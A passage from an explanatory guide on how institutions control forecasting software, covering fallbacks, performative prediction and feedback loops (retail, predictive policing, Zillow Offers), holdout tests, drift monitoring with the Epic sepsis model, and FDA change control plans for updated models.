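| Approves new benefit claims | People with no income wait for money | The agency makes provisional payments |
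| Orders medicines for a hospital pharmacy | Medicines run out | Staff reorder last month's quantities by hand |

A benefits office that uses software both to stop payments and to approve claims should have a separate switch for each. If one switch turned off both, protecting existing claimants from wrongful cuts would leave new applicants without money.

Falling back to manual work requires enough staff to do it. Suppose the hospital has 200 patients, and without the alerts a nurse must spend five minutes with each one every four hours. That takes 100 nurse-hours a day. If the hospital cut its rounds when it installed the software, it may no longer be able to switch the software off safely. The trading firms that fell back to manual work in the flash crash had a similar problem when trading volume rose nearly tenfold.

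A fallback may also have a deadline. If the pharmacy has five days' supply of insulin and deliveries take two days, staff have three days to order by hand before patients are at risk. Whoever holds the stop switch should know that deadline and be able to call in the staff who will place the order.

Staff should practise the fallback, because they forget manual procedures that they never use. In a hospital, nurses can do the scheduled rounds for a day while the software keeps running. The alerts should stay on because seriously ill patients still need them. The hospital can then see how long the rounds take and whether the nurses find patients the software missed. The drill takes 100 nurse-hours, which is a good reason not to hold it every month.

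It is risky for a warning system to halt automatically on abnormal values, because a real disaster can look like a data error. If a river authority's software stopped whenever the forecast level exceeded the historical record, it would send no warning before the worst flood in the river's history. When even a short delay could be dangerous, the software should send the warning and at the same time alert an officer, who can check the gauges and withdraw the warning if it is false. If the flood is still several hours away, the software can wait ten minutes for her to check, then send the warning unless she has blocked it.

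## Detecting forecasts that alter what they predict

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts because people or systems act on it. For example, if a river authority puts up a barrier because of a flood forecast and the streets stay dry, its records will show a predicted flood that didn't happen. The forecast may still have been right, because the barrier may have kept the water out. An institution therefore can't test such a forecast just by comparing it with what happened.

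A performative forecast, one that alters what it predicts, can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a self-fulfilling example in which a bank forecasts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can be self-defeating because drivers fill the road it recommends.

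Economists recognized long before machine learning that forecasts can alter what they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because the public could react to them and prove them wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can account for the reaction and still come true, but they did not explain how to find such a forecast.

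### A simple feedback loop

Suppose the kettle chain's branches give more shelf space to products with high forecasts, and more shelf space raises sales. Weekly sales at a branch are then

sales = a + b × forecast,

where a is what the branch would sell if the forecast were zero and b is the strength of the feedback. If a = 10 and b = 0.5, a forecast of 10 leads to sales of 15. The chain retrains the model on those sales, the model forecasts 15, and the branch sells 17.5.

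| Forecast | b = 0.5 | b = 1.2 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After one retraining | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| After two | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| After three | 18.8 | 53.7 | 6.3 |
| After four | 19.4 | 74.4 | 6.9 |
| In the long run | 20 | Grows without limit | 6.7 |

The forecast stops changing when it equals the sales it produces, which happens at a/(1 − b), or 20 in the first column. Each retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and this value by b, so the gap shrinks only if b is between −1 and 1. At b = 1.2, it grows by a fifth each time. The number of customers would eventually limit sales, but the chain might have bought far too many kettles by then. A negative b describes a self-defeating forecast, which alternates between too high and too low.

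The chain can estimate b from two retrainings by dividing the second change in the forecast by the first, as Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In the first column, the changes are 5 and 2.5, so b is 0.5. The method fails if something else changes between the two retrainings. If a cold spell raised a from 10 to 12 in that time, the second forecast would be 19.5 instead of 17.5, and the chain would wrongly calculate b as 0.9.

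### When retraining settles down

Most models have many parameters and affect many outcomes, so a single b can't describe them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining still converges on one stable model if the data and the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) meet three conditions.

- Sensitivity (ε) limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount.
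- Smoothness (β) limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- Strong convexity (γ) requires the loss to curve upwards by at least a set amount everywhere, so that each set of data has one clear best model.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. In the kettle example with squared error, β and γ are equal, so b must be between −1 and 1. If any condition fails, retraining may never converge.

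A threshold can break the sensitivity condition. In one of the paper's examples, the event never happens if the forecast is at least 50% and always happens if it is lower. The same would be true if the river authority raised a perfect barrier whenever the forecast reached 50%, on a river that would otherwise flood every year. The model forecasts a flood, the barrier prevents it, and the model is retrained on data showing no flood. It then forecasts no flood, so the authority leaves the barrier down and the town floods. When one model covers many different rivers, these jumps in outcomes at the threshold may partly average out.

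Later researchers have studied feedback that is too strong for retraining to settle on its own. Hardt adds a penalty for large forecasts, which makes retraining settle even at b = 1.2. With a penalty of 0.5 in his formula, the kettle forecast settles at 33.3, but the branch then sells 50, so the forecast is a third too low. The chain could still use such forecasts to rank products by what they would sell without the feedback, provided the feedback is equally strong for all of them.

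Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that such penalties can remove the meaningful stable models. They also prove that just past the convergence limit, finding a stable model is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, which has no known fast method. This result describes the worst case for models with many parameters, whereas the kettle example can be solved with one line of algebra.

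Retraining is also slow just below the limit. Removing 99% of the gap takes seven retrainings at b = 0.5 but ninety at b = 0.95. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the same feedback strength determines whether a model can give valid uncertainty ranges. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) lists other extensions, which cover populations whose response depends on their past as well as the current model, and several models that affect one another.

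### Why a stable forecast can be a bad one

Suppose a group of borrowers has a default rate of 10% plus half the bank's forecast, because the bank charges higher interest when it forecasts more risk. The forecast settles at 20%, and 20% of the borrowers default. The model looks perfectly calibrated, and retraining leaves it unchanged. But if the bank had forecast no risk and charged its lowest rate, only 10% would have defaulted. The Brier score would also have been better, at 0.10 instead of 0.16.

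Perdomo and colleagues showed that a stable model is close to the best one when the feedback is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed cases in which retraining converges on the worst model available. They compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement.

Accuracy is an incomplete goal, because an institution can sometimes make outcomes easier to forecast by making them worse. If a bank charged a risky borrower so much interest that he was certain to default, its forecast of a 100% chance of default would be perfectly accurate.

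Perdomo proved that an institution can efficiently find forecasts that stay calibrated however people react, even within many subgroups. But those forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. The river with the perfect barrier is a rough example. If the model forecasts 50% in half the years and 49.9% in the others, the town floods half the time. Rounded to 50%, the forecasts are well calibrated, but they don't distinguish dangerous years from safe ones.

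### How speed hides the loop

At b = 1.2, the kettle forecast grows more than sevenfold in four retrainings. If the chain retrains once a year, its buyers have four years to investigate why stock is building up. If it retrains every night on that day's sales, the same growth takes four nights, and a monthly review will find it only after it has happened.

Faster retraining does not always make things worse. At b = 0.5, it only makes the forecast reach 20 sooner. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite research suggesting that retraining becomes more stable when the model and the population change at clearly different speeds.

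Software that acts on every forecast also hides the feedback loop, because it leaves no cases that show what happens when nobody acts. Human buyers provide such cases by accident when they ignore some forecasts.

### Patrols that find the crime they look for

PredPol, an American company, sold software that forecasts where crime will happen. The software uses a model adapted from one for earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the expected crime rate in the same area. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied what happens when police record more crime in the places where the software sends them.

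"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" starts with a model in which an urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. By the paper's standard, patrols should match each area's share of crime, so if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, B should get about 52% of patrols. In the long run, B gets all of them. If crime is equally common in both areas, the split settles at a random level that depends on the crime records represented by the starting balls, so patrols don't reliably become equal.

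The loop can take a very long time to concentrate patrols in one area. Ignoring chance, if both areas start with equal records and nobody discards old ones, area A's record has to grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting size before B draws 90% of patrols. The loop works much faster when old records expire and the areas differ more. In a simulation with both features, based on drug crime in Oakland, California, the urn model sent 100% of patrols to the busier of two neighbourhoods, when 56.7% should have gone there. Adding crimes that residents reported, which do not depend on patrols, reduced the error but did not remove it.

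Ensign and colleagues propose filtering crime records before they reach the model. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to area A and 100 to area B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. On average, officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the police keep each record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols, they keep 10% of A's 90 records and 90% of B's 10, which leaves an average of nine for each area. The filter worked in the urn model, and in a simulation of PredPol it brought the forecasts close to the correct split, though they remained noisy.

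The evidence comes from a model and simulations, not from results in a real police force. The researchers assume that patrols and residents detect crime at its true rate, and warn that the correction might fail if they don't. The model also omits deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, the forecast is partly self-defeating, which would slow the loop.

According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs record earthquakes wherever they happen.

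### Zillow's home-buying business

Through its Zillow Offers service, the American property website Zillow forecast what a home would sell for, offered the owner cash, renovated the home and resold it. In February 2021, it began using its published estimate, the Zestimate, as an opening offer for some homes.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It lost about $304 million on its home-buying programme because it had paid more for homes than it then expected to sell them for. On 2 November, it announced that it would close the programme and cut a quarter of its staff. In the announcement (Zillow Group, 2021), its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". For the whole year, Zillow Group reported a pre-tax loss of $881 million in the division that included the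 programme.

Accounts of the cause differ. Two weeks earlier, Zillow had stopped signing new purchases, citing a renovation backlog and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) instead reported that the company had struggled to read the pandemic housing market and had overpaid. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also cites the amount of money the service tied up, and reports that its quarterly revenue had risen 531% in a year. A buyer that offers too much will also grow fast, so this growth is not evidence of good forecasts.

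In February 2022, Barton told investors that the remaining homes were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected (RISMedia, 2022). The forecasts behind the closure were therefore too pessimistic, so the company's errors were not only forecasts that were too high. This fits his claim that prices were unpredictable.

Zillow could have created a feedback loop if the high prices it paid fed into later estimates of nearby homes. Its 9,680 purchases were under 1% of American home sales that quarter, so any effect on national prices was probably tiny. The effect could have been larger in the cities where the company bought most, but none of these accounts measures it.

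A buyer can also lose money without moving any prices, because its offers determine which homes it gets. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000, and the company's software values half at $420,000 and half at $380,000, so its average error is zero. If the company offers those amounts, owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers, and the company buys 50 homes and loses $1 million. To detect this, the company should measure accuracy separately on the homes it buys.

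### When many institutions make similar forecasts

A forecast that has little effect when one institution acts on it can have a large effect when many do. If a single lender withdraws from a town because of a forecast, borrowers can go elsewhere, but if every lender does the same, local businesses may fail and make the forecast come true.

Shared errors also remove the protection the financial system gets when lenders make mistakes at different times. Suppose ten lenders each have a 5% chance of badly misjudging a risk in a given year, and the system can cope with two such mistakes at once. If the lenders err independently, three or more will do so together in about 1.2% of years. If they all use one model, all ten will err together in 5% of years.

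AI forecasters can be strikingly alike. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI agents, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, forecast all 104 matches and place virtual bets. The agents chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Their mistakes were alike too. One agent was wrong about 36 matches, and the four disagreed on only eight, so all four must have been wrong together at least 28 times. (The paper's text counts only eight shared misses, which does not match its accuracy figures.)

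The agents still acted differently. Their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%, mainly because they staked different amounts and some bet against the bookmakers' favourite more often than others. Similar forecasts can therefore lead to different actions, at least while institutions choose their own thresholds and stakes. If institutions also copied one another's decision rules, that difference would disappear.

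The agreement may also reflect shared information more than shared flaws in the models. All the agents could look up the betting odds, and their forecasts followed those odds almost exactly. None had a better Brier score than the odds. Good forecasters often agree, so a regulator looking for dangerous similarity should compare institutions' errors as well as their forecasts.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) presents a theoretical model of hiring in which two employers can each have good reason to adopt the same, more accurate algorithm, yet together hire worse candidates than if they had judged independently.

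The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 about two problems that AI might cause in future. Weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. AI-driven trading could also lead firms to take similar positions and worsen a market shock, much as trading firms' separate pauses did in the flash crash.

### Ways to find the loop

Ordinary monitoring can show that outcomes have changed but not whether the forecast changed them. To find out, the institution needs some cases the forecast did not affect.

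#### Random holdouts

In a holdout, the institution makes its forecast as usual but takes no action on a randomly chosen group of cases. The bank could take 400 applicants with a forecast default risk of 20% and charge a random half of them its standard rate instead of the high rate. If 20% of the borrowers on the high rate default but only 10% of those on the standard rate do, the high rate is causing about half the defaults among the borrowers who pay it. With 200 borrowers in each group, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

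The holdout group has to be chosen at random. If loan officers pick the borrowers who get the standard rate, they will probably pick the safest ones, and the difference between the groups will partly reflect that choice. The holdout group must also be separate enough that other people's responses to the forecast don't affect it. For example, a few drivers who don't see a traffic forecast will still sit in the jam it caused.

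Holdouts can also supply training data that the forecasts have not influenced. A police force that sent a tenth of its patrols to randomly chosen areas could estimate crime using only those patrols' records, though collecting enough of them would take longer.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a related test. The system gives some cases fixed test predictions, swaps them after a set period, and checks whether cases that resemble those with a certain prediction become more common. The researchers tried the test on artificial data and on real data with simulated feedback. It raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of simulated runs. It detected loops better when each period was longer, and worse when the ordinary model handled more of the cases. The test requires predictions that ignore the facts of the case, which might be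 acceptable for recommending videos but not for assessing borrowers.

#### An unpublished forecast

Sometimes a forecast changes behaviour, as when doctors treat a patient differently after seeing a risk score. To detect this, a hospital can record the score for every patient but show it to doctors for only a random half. If patients with the same score have different outcomes in the two halves, showing doctors the score is affecting those outcomes.

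An easier comparison is between the trial in which the pipeline cannot act and the period after launch. Suppose events forecast at 20% happened 12% of the time during the trial and 20% of the time after launch. The pipeline may have raised the rate, or the economy may have worsened. The institution can keep a copy of the old model running with its forecasts hidden, and watch for a widening gap between those forecasts and the live ones. That gap also has several possible causes, so it is better used to decide when to run a holdout than as a substitute for one.

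#### Simulation before release

Before launching a model, modellers can simulate how people might respond to its forecasts and retrain it on the results. Perdomo and colleagues did this with real credit data and simulated borrowers, who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. The researchers varied how strongly the borrowers responded and measured whether the model stabilised with repeated retraining. An institution can use the same method to find how strong a response would make its own pipeline unstable.

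Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how deploying different models would change the data, then choosing a model with those changes in mind. The estimate often comes from a small release, but early users may not react as later users would. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, warn that in the worst case the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them. A simulation could also supply the estimate, but it would include only the reactions its designers imagined.

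### Whether a holdout is fair

A holdout is easiest to defend when the action it withholds would burden the person. A borrower who gets the standard rate, or a family whose benefit continues despite a fraud forecast, usually gains from being in the holdout. The institution bears most of the cost, such as extra defaults or some fraud.

When the action protects people, withholding it can do serious harm. Suppose a hospital believes that its alerts cut deaths among high-risk patients from 4% to 3%. To detect that difference reliably, it would need about 5,300 patients with alerts and 5,300 without. If the hospital is right, about 53 patients in the group without alerts would die who would have survived with them. Withholding a flood warning from a village to test a forecast would be even harder to justify.

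Testing may still be justified because the action may not help. If the alerts distract nurses from other patients, the hospital could be harming everyone without ever finding out. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues ask what harm is likely with and without publishing a forecast, and an institution often can't answer without observing both cases. A holdout is therefore most defensible before launch, while informed people still disagree about whether the action works, and much less defensible afterwards.

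An institution can reduce the harm a holdout causes. If it can't introduce the alerts on every ward at once, it can draw lots for the order and use the later wards as a temporary holdout. The trial in Nigeria that paid half its households after the flood worked in a similar way. An institution can also limit the holdout to cases close to the threshold, where acting and not acting have nearly equal expected value, though the result then applies only to those cases. If a holdout could injure people, an independent ethics committee should approve the plan, which should include a rule for ending the holdout early if one group does clearly worse. The institution should also tell people that it runs holdouts, even if telling each person which group they are in would spoil the comparison.

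### The warning that worked

For a flood warning, the institution usually has to rely on better measurements rather than a holdout. Suppose the river authority gives 100 warnings, each with a forecast flood risk of 60%, and puts up its barrier each time. The barrier stops 50 of the 60 floods that would otherwise have happened. In the records, floods forecast at 60% happened 10% of the time, so the model seems to overestimate the risk sixfold. If the authority retrains the model on those records, it will forecast 10%, which is below the 20% threshold for putting up the barrier. The barrier will then stay down for the next 100 similar storms, and they will cause about 60 floods.

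The authority can avoid this by forecasting something the barrier doesn't change, such as the river's level upstream. The chain's riverside warehouse never had the problem, because moving stock upstairs doesn't affect the river. Epidemic forecasters have no such measure, because the restrictions their forecasts prompt directly change the number of infections. Health officials have to use data from places that acted later or differently to estimate what would have happened without the restrictions, and people can reasonably dispute those estimates.

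A bad forecaster can use the same reasoning to claim that any false alarm prevented a disaster. The authority should therefore write into the decision rule, before it acts, which measurement will show whether the danger was real. If the upstream gauge never reached the level that would have flooded the town without the barrier, the authority should record a false alarm.

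## Controlling models that update themselves

Retraining the river authority's model lowered its forecast chance of flooding in similar storms from 60% to 10%. If the software had retrained itself, the decision to raise the barrier would have depended on a version of the model that the authority's board had not approved.

This problem is separate from speed. Even if the authority retrained the model only once a year and had a week to review every forecast, its tests and approvals would apply to a version no longer in use. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the same concern about medical software, which could change as it learns and no longer match the version a regulator reviewed.

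### What can change after approval

| Change | Example | Why staff may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| New data | A hospital adopts a more sensitive blood test, so a positive result means something different | Nobody has touched the model |
| Retraining | Software refits the model to last month's records | It happens on a schedule |
| New prompt or tools | An engineer rewords a language model's instructions or lets it search the news | It looks like a small edit |
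| New underlying model | A supplier replaces the language model behind a service and keeps the name | The supplier may not announce it |

Changes of the first kind can come from inside the institution. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a routine update to a hospital's records software can change how the software defines a variable, and so cause wrong predictions.

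The name of a language model identifies only part of a forecasting agent built on it. Xu and colleagues divide such an agent into the policy that picks its next step, the actions it can take, its tools, its memory and the step that produces the forecast. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. An agent that saves notes about past forecasts may answer differently tomorrow even if nobody has updated it.

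### Drift and how to detect it

Drift is a change in the data or the world that makes a model less accurate than when it was tested. A well-known early case is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels from web searches. It largely missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual flu season. Google revised the model, but in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated about twice as many flu-related doctor visits as official figures showed. David Lazer and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2014 that Google's own changes to its search page had probably altered what people searched for. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

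An institution can watch for drift by comparing each week's error with a control limit, a value the error should rarely exceed if nothing has changed. Suppose the kettle chain's demand forecasts miss by 10% in an average week, and the weekly error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The chain could investigate whenever the error exceeds 12%, or only when it exceeds 13%.

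| Limit | False alarms if nothing has changed | Average wait if the usual error rises to 11% | Average wait if it rises to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | One every 44 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 13% | One every 14 years | 44 weeks | 6 weeks |

The lower limit seems better for one model. But if the chain monitors 100 product groups separately, the lower limit will produce more than two false alarms a week, compared with one every seven weeks for the higher limit.

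A running total detects small, lasting changes sooner than a simple limit. Each week the chain adds the amount by which the error exceeds 10.5%, or subtracts the shortfall, but never lets the total fall below zero. If it investigates when the total passes 5 percentage points, it will have a false alarm about once every 18 years and will detect a rise to 11% after about ten weeks, compared with 44 for the simple limit. The simple limit detects a sudden large jump faster, so the chain can use both.

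Either method needs data on actual outcomes. The chain knows its sales within a week, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, the bank can monitor the model's inputs and outputs, such as the share of applicants classed as risky. A change in that share doesn't prove the model is wrong, because applicants may have become riskier.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Epic released that version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals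 adopted it. Its formula was fixed, so this is a case of drift in a model that did not update itself.

#### The 2021 validation

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76–83%, and random guessing would achieve 50%.

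With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only about 12% involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated each from when a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that test by recognising that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Singh considered the definition of little use to patients, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

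The result was not unique to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model, covering more than 900,000 cases, and reported a pooled figure of 65%. The pandemic cannot explain Michigan's result either, because the data end in 2019.

#### Alerts in the pandemic

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

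| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, attribute the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to. Fever had been a sign of bacterial sepsis, but during the pandemic it was often a sign of COVID-19.

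That explanation is plausible but unproven, because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, which could explain why a higher share of them had alerts. Either way, the 43% rise in the number of alerts was a problem for nurses, who were already overstretched.

A control limit might have alerted the committee earlier. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. A limit three standard deviations above that average would have been 10.3%. The combined share for the 24 hospitals passed 10.3% in the second week of the outbreak, at least a week before Michigan acted. For the number of alerts, the same kind of limit would have been 1,047 a day. The number reached only 1,042 in the third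 week because the hospitals were emptying. A limit of two standard deviations, about 1,005, would have detected the rise that week. However, eight weeks is a short baseline, and one hospital's figures would vary more than the total for 24.

#### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hospitals train it on their own records, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes.

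*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. One of them, Michigan, used the old version's alerts until it changed to the new one, so it had evidently switched the old version back on at some point. The old version kept running silently. The new version ranked patients correctly 82–92% of the time, depending on the site, compared with 65–84% for the old one.

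Most alerts are still false. When each site set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a separate test of the new version, which did well when researchers counted each hospital stay once (86%) but much less well when they judged every score separately (62%), with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

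The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold, or kept its old one after the update, could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. A new version needs a new threshold as well as a new accuracy test.

### Changes a regulator approves in advance

Manufacturers of medical AI generally lock a model once a regulator has authorised it. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing such devices after release, points out that a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event, so it never reaches the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) database of reported harms. But updating the model could require a new application each time.

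A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this. The manufacturer submits it with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. The recommendations are not binding, but the exemption from reapplying has a legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, for devices that need the FDA's full approval, a change consistent with the plan requires no further application if the device remains safe and effective.

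In draft guidance for devices of all kinds, the FDA asked manufacturers to list only a few specific changes that they can test, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Manufacturers must also state whether software or people will put each change into effect, according to the consultancy RegDesk. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not give blanket permission to let a model learn by itself, put it to new uses, or replace it at will. For example, the maker of software that reads adults' lung scans might get advance permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, but would have to apply again before selling it for use in children.

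Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's developers retrained the model and tested it on patients whose records they had not used in training. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device and do no worse than the previous version within subgroups of patients.

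The first of those requirements matters more with every update. Tests of whether a new version is "no worse" than the last usually allow a small margin. If the margin is two percentage points, a model that catches 90% of cases could drop to 80% after five updates, even though each update passed. A fixed target of 87%, for example, would block the second update.

Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Public documents for 72% of the 43 covered all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users. The researchers suspect a missed opportunity and unidentified barriers, though some manufacturers may not intend to change their models. The study counted plans, so it can't show whether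 devices with plans are safer or stay accurate for longer.

### A procedure for other institutions

An institution outside medicine can copy the idea. One candidate is the insurer whose software forecasts whether a patient still needs nursing care and sends the case to a physician when the chance falls below 10%. Suppose the software also uses a supplier's language model to summarise medical notes.

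The insurer should first freeze and number each version of its forecasting system, and record that number with every forecast. A version should include everything that can alter a forecast: the fitted model, the prompt, the tools, the supplier's model, the definitions of the inputs and the threshold. If a family later disputes a denial, the insurer can rerun the version that made the forecast. Keeping these versions may also help it meet legal record-keeping duties.

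The supplier's part is the hardest to freeze. The contract should specify a dated version, notice before the supplier withdraws it, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. The insurer can also check for unannounced changes by running the same 200 stored cases every morning. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the insurer first has to measure how much the forecasts normally vary. If they usually move by two percentage points from one morning to the next and then move by seven, the supplier has probably changed something. This check could still miss a change that affects only rare cases.

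A change log then records each change, the reason for it, who approved it, which tests it passed and when it went live. The insurer also needs a list of changes that staff may make without going back to the board committee.

| Change | Required before release |
|---|---|
| Refit on one more month of records, with the same inputs | Automatic tests and approval by the head of forecasting |
| New wording in the prompt | The same, plus two weeks of running silently beside the old version |
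| New version of the supplier's language model | The same, plus a check of the 10% threshold by the chief medical officer |
| New input, new threshold or new type of patient | Fresh review by the committee |

Retesting can use the methods of the first trial, but the insurer can now also compare the new version with the old one. Suppose the two versions have the same Brier score on 4,000 recent patients, but their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold for 120 of them. Those 120 are the only patients whose treatment the update would have changed, and a physician can read their files in a few days.

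The insurer also needs to be able to return to the old version. It should keep that version ready to run and practise switching to it, because a later change elsewhere can make the old version unsafe, as happened at Knight Capital. Switching back helps only when the update caused the problem. No earlier version of the Epic model would have accounted for COVID-19, so Michigan needed a way to work without alerts.

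Finally, the committee should review the whole system again after certain events, even if every change was on the list. One is a control-limit alarm that staff can't explain within a week. Another is a buildup of small changes. If each monthly refit alters 1% of decisions, up to 24% could differ after two years. The insurer should therefore compare each new version with the last one the committee reviewed, and ask for a new review when more than 5% of decisions differ.

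The procedure takes staff time and could delay an urgent repair, although staff can halt denials or go back to the old version while they test the repair. Staff may also be tempted to log a major change as a routine refit, so the internal auditor should check some entries against the files.

### Whether freezing makes a model worse

The main objection to freezing a model is that it becomes less accurate as its data ages. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the first version of the Epic model, built on data about ten years old, although the second version did better at every site they tested. Those organisations would probably gain by switching, but the comparison does not show how much accuracy the first version lost through age, because the second also used a different statistical method, a different definition of sepsis and each hospital's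 own records.

A frozen model still takes in new data. The kettle chain's model can use this morning's weather forecast and yesterday's sales without changing its formula. Only the relationship it learned between weather and sales becomes outdated, and that usually changes more slowly than the data.

How often to update depends partly on cost. Suppose a frozen model's error grows by half a percentage point a month, and each extra point costs the chain $10,000 a month in badly chosen stock. If the chain updates every n months, the extra error averages 0.25n points and costs $2,500n a month. If each update costs $10,000 to test, testing costs $10,000/n a month. The total is lowest with an update every two months, at $10,000 a month, compared with $12,500 for monthly updates and about $30,800 for yearly ones.

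Automatic tests that cost $100 would shorten the best interval to about six days. But if one update in fifty passes the tests with a fault that costs $50,000, faults add an average of $1,000 to the cost of each update, and the best interval becomes about three weeks. It is therefore usually a mistake to freeze a model for years or to update it every night merely because the software allows it.

The objection is weakest when conditions change suddenly. In April 2020, a sepsis model that retrained every night would have had only a few weeks of data on COVID-19 patients, and doctors were still working out which of them also had bacterial infections. The model might have learned to discount fever, then missed ordinary sepsis once COVID-19 cases fell. Michigan's committee could turn the alerts off faster than anyone could have built and tested a better model.

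## Legal duties, records and appeals

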